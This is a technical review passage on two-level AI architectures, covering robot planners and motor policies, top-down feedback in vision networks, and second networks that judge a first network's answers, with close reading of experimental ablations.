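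Many robot designers use two modules. The higher one, the planner, is usually a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images). It runs about one to ten times a second and decides what the robot should do next. The lower one, the motor policy, runs faster and turns the planner's output into movement. Designers often call the planner "System 2" and the motor policy "System 1", after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's names for slow, deliberate thinking and fast, automatic thinking.

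In the reinforcement-learning hierarchies, the manager helped mostly by improving exploration. These robots learn mainly by imitating recorded demonstrations, so they would get little of that benefit, and a planner would have to help in some other way.

### Hi Robot: commands in words

The simplest thing to pass from planner to motor policy is a short written command. Shi, Ichter and colleagues (2025), in *Hi Robot*, describe a system of this kind from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. Both of its modules began as copies of the same vision-language model, with three billion parameters. The researchers trained one copy to write commands and the other to output robot actions, which makes it a vision-language-action model. The system works as follows:

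1. The planner reads the camera images and the user's request, such as "can you make me a vegetarian sandwich?"
2. It writes a command, such as "pick up one slice of bread", and may add a reply for the robot to speak aloud.
3. The motor policy reads the command, the images and the positions of the joints and grippers, and outputs a chunk of actions to carry out in order.
4. The motor policy continues under the same command until the planner runs again, which happens after one second or as soon as the user speaks.

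The planner represents p(command | images, request), and the motor policy represents p(actions | images, joint positions, command). The motor policy never receives the request, so anything in the request that should affect the movement has to pass through the command.

The planner receives no activations from the motor policy and no signal that a command has succeeded or failed. Like the manager in FeUdal Networks, it monitors the motor policy only through the results of its behaviour. If the robot has picked up a bowl and the user says "that's not trash", the planner can see the bowl in the gripper, work out what "that" refers to, and order the robot to put it down. But it can't tell in advance whether the motor policy will manage an unfamiliar grasp. Shi and colleagues list this as a limitation, noting that the modules train separately and each adapts to the other's abilities only through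 the training examples.

Those examples came from people driving the robots by remote control. The researchers cut the recordings into segments of one to three seconds and labelled each with a skill, such as "pick up KitKat". The labels alone would not have prepared the planner for unusual requests, so the researchers showed each scene and its label to a large vision-language model and had it invent something a user might have said beforehand, such as "Can you get me something sweet?" for the KitKat. They then trained the planner on both the labels and the invented requests.

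### Separating the planner from its training data

Hi Robot adds a planner and the synthetic requests to an ordinary motor policy, and Shi and colleagues tested the two additions separately. Their robots cleared tables, made sandwiches and collected groceries, with 20 trials per task for each method. Many requests conflicted with what the robots had practised. For instance, the table-clearing recordings always ended with an empty table, but a test user might ask the robot to clear only the trash, or only "the yellowish things".

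| Version | Planner | Synthetic requests in training | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hi Robot | Fine-tuned model | Yes | Followed restrictions and mid-task corrections |
| Hi Robot without synthetic data | Fine-tuned model | No | Named objects well but ignored restrictions |
| GPT-4o as planner | Much larger general model | No | Misidentified objects and lost track of the task |
| Human expert as planner | A person typing commands | Not applicable | Motor policy carried out commands almost flawlessly |
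| Flat policy | None | No | Fell back on habits, such as clearing everything |
| Flat policy with synthetic data | None | Yes | Often cleared everything and struggled with corrections |

The human expert's results suggest that most of the remaining failures came from the planner's choice of command, and few from the movements. GPT-4o is larger than Hi Robot's planner but was not trained on the robot's own data, and it chose worse commands, once telling the robot to "pick up bermuda triangle". Hi Robot's instruction accuracy, the share of commands that fitted both the request and the scene, averaged over 40% higher than GPT-4o's.

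The last row tests whether Hi Robot's gain is a side effect of the synthetic data. The flat policy did worse than Hi Robot even with that data, so the data can't account for the whole gain. Hi Robot's larger size might account for some of it, since it uses two three-billion-parameter models and the flat policy uses only one. Shi and colleagues did not include a flat policy of twice the size.

The scoring is another reason for some caution about instruction accuracy. The evaluator did not know which method was running, but a flat policy writes no commands, so the evaluator had to infer the intended action from the robot's movements. The other measure, the proportion of objects that ended up in the right place, avoids this problem.

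### π0.5: the same network with and without the planning step

Shi and colleagues did not think the two separate networks were essential and suggested combining them, which Physical Intelligence did in its next system, π0.5. Given the instruction "clean the bedroom", the model first writes a subtask, such as "pick up pillow", and then uses those words as context when it produces actions. *π0.5* (2025) compares this to chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a language model writes intermediate steps before its answer. π0.5 therefore makes decisions at two levels with only one network. Planning is a step the network performs, and researchers can skip it without changing the number of parameters.

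The researchers tested the robot in homes that were not in its training data. Comparing three of the versions they tested separates the effect of the planning step from the effect of the data that came with it.

| Version | Subtask examples in training | Writes a subtask while running |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | Yes | Yes |
| "Implicit" high level | Yes | No |
| No high level | No | No |

The full model did best. The implicit version came second, ahead of the alternative planners and the version without subtask examples.

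The implicit version outperformed the version with no high level, which shows that the subtask examples improved the robot's actions even when the network never wrote a subtask. Part of the apparent benefit of planning therefore came from training on these examples. Learning to predict "pick up pillow" from an image of an untidy bedroom presumably taught the network what matters in such a scene, and it could use this directly when choosing actions.

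The full model's lead over the implicit version measures how much the planning step helps at run time, but it may overstate that benefit. The network had learned to act with a written subtask in its context, and may have come to depend on it, as the warehouse cart's driver did on its supervisor. A network trained from the start to predict subtasks but act without them might have come closer to the full model.

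Hi Robot's flat policy was also trained on the higher module's data, but it did badly. The difference is most likely due to the kind of instruction. "Clean the bedroom" stays the same throughout the task and describes roughly what the robot would do anyway, so a network can learn the usual order of subtasks during training. "Leave the rest" arrives halfway through and conflicts with what the robot would normally do. A separate step that rereads the request every second and converts it into a command the motor policy can already follow probably helps in that case. Neither experiment included the other's kind of instruction, so this explanation is untested.

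### Helix and GR00T N1: vectors in place of words

Other designs send numbers from the planner to the motor controller. In Helix, which the robot maker Figure announced in February 2025, a planner with seven billion parameters runs seven to nine times a second. Each time, it sends a single vector to an 80-million-parameter motor policy, which updates the robot's movements 200 times a second, so each vector guides about 22 to 29 updates. Figure presented Helix through demonstrations.

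Nvidia's GR00T N1 has a similar layout for humanoid robots. Its vision-language model turns camera images and the user's instruction into internal vectors about ten times a second. A second network uses those vectors to refine random numbers into a sequence of actions, producing 120 motor commands a second. According to *GR00T N1* (2025), the released version has 2.2 billion parameters, including 1.34 billion in the vision-language model.

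The two networks in GR00T N1 train together, which Hi Robot's text interface doesn't allow. Training can use errors in the robot's movements to adjust the vision-language model directly, so that model can learn to send whatever helps the motor network. FeUdal Networks avoided this kind of training to keep its goals meaningful. In GR00T N1, the vectors might encode a plan, or they might only describe the scene in a convenient form, in which case "System 2" would be closer to a perception system than to a planner.

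GR00T N1 outperformed other imitation-learning systems on standard simulated tasks. But such systems differ in pretraining and data as well as structure, so the result does not isolate the effect of having two levels.

Vectors can also carry details that are hard to put into words. Berman and colleagues found some evidence of this when they replaced a robot's camera images with written descriptions from a strong vision model. Two newer Claude models did slightly worse with the text, and the performance of Google's Gemini 3.1 fell more, but older Claude models did better. Hi Robot limits the loss of detail by giving its motor policy the camera images as well as the command.

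When the planner sends commands in words, a human operator has the advantage of being able to read the current command while the robot is moving and type a replacement, as the human expert did in the Hi Robot tests. The researchers could also substitute GPT-4o for the planner without retraining the motor policy. GR00T N1 accepts instructions in ordinary language, but its modules communicate through vectors, which are lists of numbers. Someone would have to train a probe to find out what the vectors contained, and use a form of steering to correct them. A replacement planner would have to produce vectors that the motor network had been trained to use.

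A readable command doesn't show why the planner chose it, and the motor policy may fail to carry it out. In Hi Robot, the human expert's control was effective only because the motor policy followed the expert's commands.

### Language models supervising a finished motor policy

In all of these systems, the designers trained the planner and motor policy to suit each other. Berman and colleagues instead gave a general language model control over a motor policy that already worked, a vision-language-action model called MolmoAct. They tested the combination on a simulated robot arm in kitchen scenes, with tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. At each step, MolmoAct proposed a movement as seven numbers, and the language model could accept, edit or replace it.

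On 40 standard tasks of a familiar kind, MolmoAct did worse with every language model that supervised it than it did alone, although the best supervisors preserved most of its performance. The language models completed between 0% and 5.5% of attempts without MolmoAct, and all of them did far better with it, but that gain measures what the motor policy contributes.

Berman and colleagues traced the loss to interference by counting how often each model left MolmoAct's proposal unchanged. Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model in most of their tests, did worse here than two older Claude models because it overrode good proposals too often.

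They then designed three new tasks that MolmoAct never completed on its own. The more recent Claude models deferred to it less on these tasks than on familiar ones, which suggests that they could recognise when it was failing. Older models deferred at about the same rate whether its proposals were good or bad. Recognising a failure was not enough to fix it, which matches Shakarian's warning about error detectors. Several models did slightly better than MolmoAct, but only Mythos Preview solved a substantial share of the new tasks.

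This is some evidence that a higher module helps with novelty, but the test included only 36 attempts per model. MolmoAct scored zero, so adding a supervisor could not have lowered its score. The gain also doesn't prove that the two modules worked well together, because a language model that replaces every proposal is controlling the arm itself.

Berman and colleagues also gave the models a simpler aid, a cursor that they could move over the gripper's camera image to identify an object and measure its distance. On ten tasks without MolmoAct, the cursor raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%. In many failures, the model lacked basic spatial information that a more elaborate hierarchy would not have supplied.

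### Robots in late 2026

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduces it as a vision-language-action model, so on its own it corresponds to the lower module. Google also makes a separate series of planners called Gemini Robotics-ER, for "embodied reasoning". *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* (Byrne and Xia, 2025) describes an earlier member of that series as a high-level reasoning model that plans tasks, estimates progress and can call a vision-language-action model to carry out the tasks.

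DeepMind used the ER model and Gemini Robotics 2.5 together on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that the ER model kept track of the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. Together they succeeded 96% of the time.

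The 96% success rate comes from a demonstration, with no reported score for the motor policy alone. DeepMind also did not disclose the number of trials, according to 凤凰网. With 25 trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 99%, and with 1,000, from about 95% to 97%. In laboratory tests on more than 200 tasks, Gemini Robotics 2.5 raised success rates by 30% to 100% over an earlier baseline, depending on the type of task. Those tests compare motor policies and don't measure what a planner adds.

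DeepMind also released a test of whether people can use spoken and written instructions to make a robot do something harmful. It contains hundreds of dangerous requests disguised as ordinary ones. Gemini Robotics ER 2, a planner from July 2026, resisted 82% of them, and the newer general model Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5%.

As general models improve, some researchers now question whether the layer between planner and movement needs to be a learned policy. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a common three-part design: a vision-language model, a learned vision-language-action model, and a "System 0" controller that coordinates the whole body. It replaces the middle part with a library of ready-made skills, such as walking to a place, picking something up or opening a drawer. The planner chooses a skill and receives a report of how it went, feedback that Hi Robot's planner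 lacked. Guided by OpenAI's GPT Astra, a humanoid tidied a kitchen it had never seen and fetched medicine from a remembered location. These were also demonstrations, with no comparison to a matched system that kept the learned policy.

Rankings suggest something similar. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from several robot-control benchmarks into one ranking. General language models now hold the top two places, ahead of every architecture designed specifically for robots. But the ranking compares whole systems, so it can't show which of their parts made the difference.

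The same limit applies to the test in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis published in November 2026. Language models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, on ten household and industrial tasks. The models worked as coding agents, writing and running programs to move the robot. Each had five practice attempts per task and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

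OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, compared with 43 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 41 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt. Four months earlier, Berman and colleagues had found that no model could get a simulated G1 to stand up from a collapsed position, and concluded that language models could not control humanoids without a pretrained motor policy. Better models may explain the change, or a ready-made walking controller may have done the balancing. Researchers would need to run the same models with and without such a controller to find out.

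Handling objects was much less reliable than walking. In 90 attempts at loading the dishwasher, the models got five dishes into the rack. In the laundry task, none of them finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

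## Perception networks in which later layers correct earlier ones

A standard image-recognition network passes information in one direction, from early layers that respond to simple features such as edges to later layers that respond to whole objects. Top-down feedback adds connections in the other direction, so that a later layer (the higher module) can change the activity of an earlier one (the lower module). Unlike a robot's planner, the higher module here reads and changes activations directly.

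Reading shows why correction by later layers might help. People find it easier to tell an E from an O inside a word such as READ than when the letter stands alone. McClelland and Rumelhart explained this in 1981 with a model in which partial recognition of the word strengthens the detector for the letter. This feedback should help most when the input is poor.

A later layer has to respond before it can influence an earlier one, so a network with feedback processes the same image repeatedly, and the extra steps might improve its answer by themselves. Lateral connections, which return a layer's previous activity to the same layer, also provide extra steps but carry no information from later layers. A fair test of feedback therefore keeps the lateral connections and the number of steps, and removes only the feedback from later layers.

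### Predictive coding

Predictive coding is a theory of the brain that Rao and Ballard applied to vision in 1999. Each layer predicts the activity of the layer below, and the error in that prediction corrects the layer that made it. Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues (2021), in *Predify*, adapted the idea to modern image classifiers. Their rule for updating layer n is

new e(n) = β × forward input + λ × prediction from above + (1 − β − λ) × old e(n) − α × error gradient

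Here e(n) is the layer's activity, and the forward input is the signal from the layer below. The error is the squared difference between the activity of the layer below and this layer's prediction of it. The gradient measures how that error would change if e(n) rose slightly.

Suppose that each layer has a single unit. The image has the value 2.0 and sends a forward input of 1.0 to the first layer, whose activity is also 1.0. The layer above predicts that this activity should be 0.6. The first layer predicts the image by multiplying its own activity by 1.5, which gives 1.5 instead of 2.0. The gradient is 2 × (1.5 − 2.0) × 1.5 = −1.5. With the paper's standard settings (β = 0.8, λ = 0.1, α = 0.01), the new activity is

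0.8 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1.0 − 0.01 × (−1.5) = 0.975

The prediction from above lowers the activity by 0.04, and the error correction raises it by 0.015. Repeating the step with the same prediction would change the activity little, because the forward input keeps it near 1.0. Larger corrections require the other layers to change too.

Rao and Ballard's version has no forward-input term, so information travels upwards only as prediction errors. Choksi and colleagues added one and found that it made training more stable. In both versions, the higher layer contains a model of the lower one, as Nelson and Narens required of a meta level.

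### Predify: feedback for a finished classifier

Choksi and colleagues added these dynamics to two networks, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, that could already classify photographs. They froze the original weights and trained only the new feedback connections, using clean images and no labels. Before the first update, each system gives the same answers as the original network. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after 15 updates, on images with increasing amounts of random pixel noise.

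| Noise level | VGG16 before | VGG16 after | EfficientNetB0 before | EfficientNetB0 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.6 | 71.5 | 77.3 | 75.4 |
| 0.5 | 35.6 | 38.6 | 57.7 | 56.2 |
| 0.75 | 16.7 | 18.5 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| 1.0 | 5.6 | 7.1 | 17.0 | 23.6 |

VGG16 gained 1.5 to 3 points of accuracy at each noise level. EfficientNetB0 gained up to 6.6 points under heavy noise but lost accuracy on clean and moderately noisy images.

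In this design, the gains require the feedback connections. If λ and α are both zero, each layer averages its activity with an identical forward input, so extra steps alone change nothing. But the comparison does not show that feedback uses the added parameters and computation better than, for example, a deeper classifier would.

On a broader benchmark with 19 kinds of image corruption, the standard settings helped with several kinds of noise but did not improve the average score. The average improved only after the researchers tuned the settings on images with Gaussian noise, one of the 19 corruptions. The original classifiers received no equivalent tuning.

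Choksi and colleagues also tested adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to make a network misclassify it. On average, the attacks succeeded less often after more updates, with some reversals, but both systems still resisted them far less well than the best defences. The method was difficult to extend to ResNets, another common family of classifiers. In related experiments, ResNets became more robust when researchers tuned the settings separately for each type of noise, but a single setting that worked for all types was hard to find.

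The paper's appendix also contains a good example of a weak baseline. A predictive-coding network from 2018 scored just over 70% on a standard image test, while the same kind of network without feedback (its feedforward counterpart) scored about 60%. Choksi and colleagues raised the feedforward network's score to 70% with small changes to its training schedule. Adding normalisation layers raised it to an average of 72%, level with the predictive-coding network, which did not benefit from those layers in the same way.

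### Modules that choose between input from above and below

Feedback can also be selective. Mittal, Lamb and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Combine Top-Down and Bottom-Up Signals in Recurrent Neural Networks*, introduced bidirectional recurrent independent mechanisms, or BRIMs. The network has two layers, each divided into several small recurrent modules. At every time step, a module in the lower layer does the following:

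1. It produces a query, a vector that depends on its own previous state.
2. It compares the query with vectors from three sources: the current input, the higher layer's previous state, and a "null" source that contains only zeros.
3. It converts the resulting scores into weights that sum to 1, and takes a weighted mixture of the sources. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 would give weights of about 67%, 24% and 9%.
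4. If it is among the modules that give the least weight to the null source, it updates its state and exchanges information with the others in its layer. Otherwise, it keeps its old state.

The lower module's state thus helps determine how much the higher layer influences it, whereas in most two-level designs the higher module alone determines this.

In the main tests, the network received images one pixel at a time, and the resolution changed after training. Training used handwritten digits at 14 × 14 pixels and small colour photographs at 16 × 16. The table gives accuracy in per cent at the largest test sizes, averaged over three runs. An LSTM is a standard recurrent network without separate modules.

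| Network | Digits, 24 × 24 | Photographs, 32 × 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer LSTM | 22.9 | 33.2 |
| Two-layer LSTM with top-down path | 25.3 | 42.1 |
| Two-layer LSTM with attention | 31.0 | 40.0 |
| Two-layer LSTM with attention and top-down path | 20.8 | 43.0 |
| Two layers of modules, no top-down path | 50.3 | 46.8 |
| BRIMs | 51.4 | 52.2 |

The last two rows are the ablation. Every version takes the same number of steps, one per pixel. The top-down path added 5.4 points on photographs but only 1.1 on digits, and it made the LSTM with attention much worse on digits. Dividing the network into modules and letting them select their inputs accounted for most of the improvement over an ordinary LSTM. Size probably doesn't explain the improvement, since BRIMs and the LSTM each had about 1.5 million parameters on the photographs, and larger LSTMs did worse.

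On ordinary photographs, the modules gave the higher layer only 2.9% of their attention on average. They gave it more when Mittal and colleagues replaced some of a photograph's pixels with random values. This fits the idea that feedback matters most when the input is unreliable, but a change in attention does not show that the answers improved.

In another test, BRIMs had to add up marked numbers in a long stream of distractors. After training with two marked numbers in streams of 1,000, they made almost no error on streams of 2,000, and they also beat an LSTM when there were more numbers to add. With ten marked numbers, however, their error was larger than that of guessing at random given how many numbers to add. BRIMs also outscored a single layer of modules on seven of ten Atari games. Neither experiment included a version with two layers and no top-down path, so they provide little evidence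 about the effect of feedback.

### Whether modules specialise

Modules are supposed to help because each learns a different part of the task, so a new situation requires only a new combination of modules. Three of the BRIMs researchers later tested whether this happens in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie, 2022). They trained about 20,000 networks on artificial tasks made of known rules. Each example had a label indicating which rule applied, much as a label might indicate whether to add or multiply the numbers 1 and 2. The tasks had between 2 and 32 rules, and each modular network had one module per rule.

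They compared four designs:

- a single network with no modules
- a modular network that learned from the whole input which modules to use
- a modular network that learned this from the rule label alone
- a modular network in which the researchers assigned one module to each rule

The network with assigned modules usually did best, both on familiar data and on longer sequences or more widely spread inputs. Its advantage grew with the number of rules. The ordinary modular network generally beat the single network, but often only slightly. With few rules, the single network sometimes did better.

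The learned modules specialised poorly. Some were never active while others handled several rules, which the researchers call collapse. Collapse became worse as the number of rules grew, and learning from the rule label alone only partly prevented it. Training on the task's error was not enough to make the network divide the work cleanly, much as training on the task's reward fails to keep learned options distinct.

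These networks had no top-down path, and the researchers did not tune their training settings. The results still weaken the explanation that BRIMs succeeded because its modules divided the task into reusable parts. The modules did improve performance at new resolutions, but the accuracy scores don't show that they divided the task this way. The modules might instead have made the network easier to train.

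### Feedback or extra steps?

Greco, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2025) ran a more carefully matched test in *Sensory Robustness through Top-Down Feedback and Neural Stochasticity in Recurrent Vision Models*. All their networks had three convolutional layers with lateral connections and processed each image for ten steps. Half also had feedback from the top layer to the bottom one, but the same total number of parameters as the rest. The researchers trained several copies of each version, with and without dropout, which randomly silences units during training.

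On clean images, all versions reached about 70% accuracy, with the networks without feedback slightly ahead. Under pixel noise, feedback made networks with dropout more accurate but networks without dropout less accurate. Networks with both feedback and dropout did best under noise and against adversarial attacks, although at high attack strengths feedback helped even without dropout.

In *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away*, Kang, Midler and colleagues (2026) compared how well 23 architectures could name both items in pictures of two items, such as a bag and a boot, with one covering 50% to 75% of the other. A recurrent network that ran for one step did worse than the multi-step versions with the same parameters, and five steps worked better than two. But a feedforward network with 12 convolutional layers beat most of the recurrent networks and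 nearly matched the best one, which ran for ten steps.

Performance depended more on computational depth than on the number of parameters. Computational depth is the number of transformations on the longest route from input to output, which increases with more layers or more steps. Top-down connections were not needed. Many arrangements of them trained poorly, and Kang and colleagues reported only the four that could compete with the other recurrent networks.

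Extra steps may also explain some resistance to attacks. *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (2026) reports that more rounds of refinement made one family of networks more resistant to attackers who know their weights, though the effect was small or inconsistent in a variant.

Computational depth also complicates the comparison by Greco and colleagues, because networks that run for the same number of steps can differ in depth. With three layers and ten steps, the longest route through a network with lateral connections has about a dozen transformations. Feedback from the top layer to the bottom lets information pass through all three layers at every step, so the longest route has about 30. Depth can't fully explain the results, though, because the feedback networks trained without dropout had the same extra depth and did worse under pixel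 noise.

Whether a network needs feedback thus seems to depend on the problem. Depth of any kind was enough to handle occlusion when the networks had trained on occluded images. For unfamiliar pixel noise, feedback can provide a benefit that lateral steps do not, if training prepares the network to use it. Newer designs don't always separate feedback from depth. Calhas and Oliveira (2026), in *Deep Feedback Models*, credit feedback with more stable and robust learning, but their design returns a high-level vector to the network's input, so each round of feedback is also another full pass.

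### When feedback changes behaviour but not accuracy

Tugsbayar, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Top-down feedback in deep neural networks leads to functional differences*, built networks with four visual regions and three auditory ones. Feedback multiplied a unit's existing activity, so it could amplify a response but not start one. In a second version, feedback could also weakly activate units directly. In the "brainlike" network, visual regions sent forward input to auditory regions and received feedback from them.

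The networks had to identify an ambiguous image with the help of a sound, ignore a misleading sound when the image was clear, and do the same with images and sounds reversed. A control network had the same connections, but all those between regions carried ordinary forward input. It was about as accurate as the brainlike network with the second kind of feedback. In reply to reviewers, Tugsbayar and colleagues wrote that they did not claim the brainlike design was superior.

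Feedback affected which sense the network relied on. When an ambiguous image and an ambiguous sound disagreed, the brainlike network consistently favoured the image, while the control's bias varied with the task and its random starting weights. In a version that switched between tasks, the brainlike network learned to ignore misleading sounds faster than any other network, but was slower to ignore misleading images.

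Feedback makes a network easier to direct only if someone can set an input to the feedback path, which a fixed preference of this kind does not allow. Luo and Konkle (2025) describe an earlier network in which an outside goal signal, such as a category to look for, directs attention through long-range feedback. Their own experiments examined what the same feedback does without a goal signal.

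## Second networks that judge a first network's answers or adjust its learning

A second network can estimate whether a first network's answer is right without changing the first network's activity. This differs from the vision networks, in which feedback from a higher layer directly changed the activity of a lower one. Psychologists in Brussels built well-known networks of this kind as models of human awareness. Other researchers have since tested whether adding such a second network improves the first network's performance, and some have built modules that adjust how another module learns.

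### Betting on an answer

Psychologists sometimes measure awareness by asking people to bet on their own answers. The method is useful for studying blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex can locate objects they report not seeing. In a 2007 experiment by Persaud, McLeod and Cowey, a patient known as GY located faint stimuli correctly in 74% of trials but bet high on only about one in six of those correct answers, and so often seemed not to know that they were correct.

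Cleeremans, Timmermans and Pasquali (2007), in *Consciousness and metarepresentation*, looked for a simple mechanism that could separate the ability to do a task from the ability to judge whether it was done correctly. Their first network learned to recognise digits from the seven segments of a watch display. A second network took the first network's 100 hidden units (the units between input and output) as its input, and had one output unit for a high bet and one for a low bet. It was trained to bet high when the first network named the digit correctly and low when it did not.

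The second network's bets on whether the first network was right became less accurate before they improved. Early in training, the first network misnamed most digits and the second mostly bet low. After about 40 passes through the training data, the first network was right half the time, so favoring either bet didn't help, and the betting was no better than chance. Later, the first network was usually right and the second mostly bet high. A second network can therefore score well by tracking how often the first one is right overall, even if it can't tell a right answer from a wrong one.

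### The comparator

Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans (2010), in *Know thyself*, gave the second network a different input in two of their three simulations. The first network learned to reproduce its own input. A comparator then subtracted the network's output from its input, unit by unit, and passed the differences to the two betting units. An invented trial with four possible positions shows the steps:

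1. A stimulus appears at position 2, so the input is (0.01, 0.80, 0.02, 0.01).
2. The first network outputs (0.02, 0.70, 0.03, 0.02). The largest value is at position 2, which becomes the answer.
3. The comparator subtracts output from input and gets (−0.01, 0.10, −0.01, −0.01), which adds up to 0.07.
4. The high-bet unit has learned to compute 0.8 minus this sum, which is 0.73, and the low-bet unit 0.2 plus the sum, which is 0.27. The high bet wins.

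On a noisier trial, the input might be (0.30, 0.35, 0.28, 0.05) and the output (0.12, 0.05, 0.10, 0.04). The first network answers "position 1", which is wrong. The differences between input and output add up to 0.67, so the high-bet unit gives 0.13 and the low-bet unit gives 0.87, and the second network bets low.

The comparator works here because the input contains the right answer, which isn't true of most tasks. A photograph of a dog, for example, does not contain the word "dog". In the third simulation, a card game in which the first network had to learn which decks paid best, Pasquali and colleagues went back to having the second network read the first network's hidden units.

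With clear stimuli, the first network was right in 80% of trials, and the bets were advantageous (high on a right answer or low on a wrong one) in 66%. With noisy stimuli, the figures were 78.5% and 48.5%. Betting high every time would have been advantageous more often in both conditions. The model was meant to imitate people, including GY's poor betting, so this does not count against it, but it shows that a monitor can be informative and still use its information badly.

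The second network's bets helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. With noisy stimuli, it bet high on 37% of right answers and 9% of wrong ones. If the system had answered only when the bet was high, 94% of its answers would have been right, but it would have answered in only 31% of trials. In *Higher order thoughts in action*, Timmermans, Schilbach and colleagues (2012) analysed the model with signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two cases apart from a general preference for one response. They came to a similar conclusion, finding that noise left the second network's ability to tell right from wrong intact but made it strongly prefer low bets.

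The second network could also judge answers about material it had not been trained on. In the artificial grammar simulation, the first network had to distinguish letter strings that followed hidden rules from strings that broke them. Pasquali and colleagues first trained the second network on random patterns and froze its weights. They then reset the first network and trained it on the grammar. Timmermans and colleagues found that as the first network learned, the second network became better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, even though the second network's own weights stayed fixed.

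None of these second networks could help with the task. Timmermans and colleagues list the second network's inability to influence the first as a limitation. In Nelson and Narens's terms, it is a "spylike" mechanism, which receives information but has no control.

Estimating confidence may not require a second network. Kanai, Takatsuki and Fujisawa (2025) point out in *Meta-representations as representations of processes* that a standard classifier already turns its outputs into probabilities. They doubt that such a simple calculation means the system represents its own processing.

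### MAPS and its six settings

*MAPS* (2025) tests whether a betting network also improves the first network's work. Pasquali and Cleeremans were on the team. The design keeps the comparator and adds a "cascade", which builds up activation gradually over 50 steps:

new activation = 0.02 × incoming signal + 0.98 × old activation

If a unit starts at zero and receives a steady signal of 1, it reaches 0.02 after one step, about 0.04 after two and about 0.64 after 50.

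The researchers compared six settings, with and without each addition. The table gives percentages averaged over 450 training runs per setting. The blindsight results are for clear stimuli, and the grammar networks trained for either 3 or 12 passes through the data.

| Second network | Cascade | Blindsight: task | Blindsight: bets | Grammar, 3 passes: task | Grammar, 3 passes: bets | Grammar, 12 passes: task | Grammar, 12 passes: bets |
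|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 95 | 50 | 54 | 14 | 63 | 38 |
| No | First network | 97 | 50 | 61 | 17 | 64 | 39 |
| Yes | None | 96 | 86 | 57 | 83 | 64 | 59 |
| Yes | First network | 97 | 85 | 62 | 82 | 66 | 58 |
| Yes | Second network | 96 | 87 | 56 | 87 | 63 | 61 |
| Yes | Both | 97 | 86 | 62 | 82 | 65 | 58 |

The second network greatly improved the bets, as expected, since the other systems had no network trained to place them. It improved task performance much less. In the blindsight task, essentially all of the gain came from the cascade, and the second network alone made no statistically significant difference. In the grammar task with little training, the second network alone added 3 points, the cascade alone added 7, and the two together added 8.

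A second network would therefore add at most about 2 points to what the cascade achieves alone. The researchers tested each setting against the plain system, not against the cascade alone, so they did not establish whether this gain was real.

### Five small video games

The researchers also added both parts to a reinforcement-learning agent and trained it on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. The next table gives the average test score after 500,000 steps, from three training runs per setting.

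| Game | Neither | Cascade only | Second network only | Second network, cascade in first | Second network, cascade in second | Second network, cascade in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | 20.2 | 28.6 | 19.8 | 29.6 | 26.9 | 24.4 |
| Breakout | 5.8 | 6.1 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| Seaquest | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Asterix | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Freeway | 24.6 | 24.0 | 16.5 | 20.0 | 26.1 | 21.6 |

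The results differed by game. In Space Invaders, the cascade alone was enough to raise the score. In Seaquest, neither the cascade nor the second network helped alone, but every combination of the two at least doubled the score. In Asterix, the second network alone produced the largest gain, and adding a cascade reduced it. In Freeway, no setting reliably beat the plain agent, and one did significantly worse. In Breakout, there was no significant gain in test play.

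*MAPS* suggests that the combination matters most in complex games with many moving obstacles. That fits Seaquest but does not explain why the cascade reduced the second network's benefit in Asterix, which also has many moving enemies.

Three runs are also very few. With groups that small, a difference must be about 2.8 standard errors to pass a standard two-sided test, compared with about 2 in large samples. The Seaquest gain passes this stricter test when the cascade is in the first network or in both, and so does the gain from the second network alone in Asterix. But the Asterix gain was no longer significant after more training. A shorter paper on MAPS, in the workshop proceedings *ToM4AI 2025* edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025), reports average scores after a million steps of 5.5 with the second network alone and 2.5 for the plain agent.

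### What the judgement changes

The second network might help in two ways. It could change the first network's behaviour during play, for example by making it reconsider after a low bet. Or it could affect only training, where errors in the bets would lead to changes in the first network's weights. The equations in *Metacognitive Architecture for Perceptual and Social Systems* (Vargas Mazuera, 2025), a master's thesis on MAPS, include only the effect on training. In them, the first network learns from two losses in turn, one for its task and one for the bets, but no bet is fed back into an answer or an action.

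In this design, the second network monitors during play but regulates the first only during training, so switching it off in a finished agent should not change how the agent plays. During training it serves as an extra objective, like the subtask examples that improved π0.5's actions even when the robot wrote no subtask.

In the games, this objective has little to do with judging an answer. The comparator subtracts a reconstruction of the input, made from the agent's hidden units, from the input itself. It receives neither the chosen action nor the agent's estimates of how good each action is. The correct bet is "high" if the latest reward exceeds a running average:

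new average = 0.45 × latest reward + 0.55 × old average

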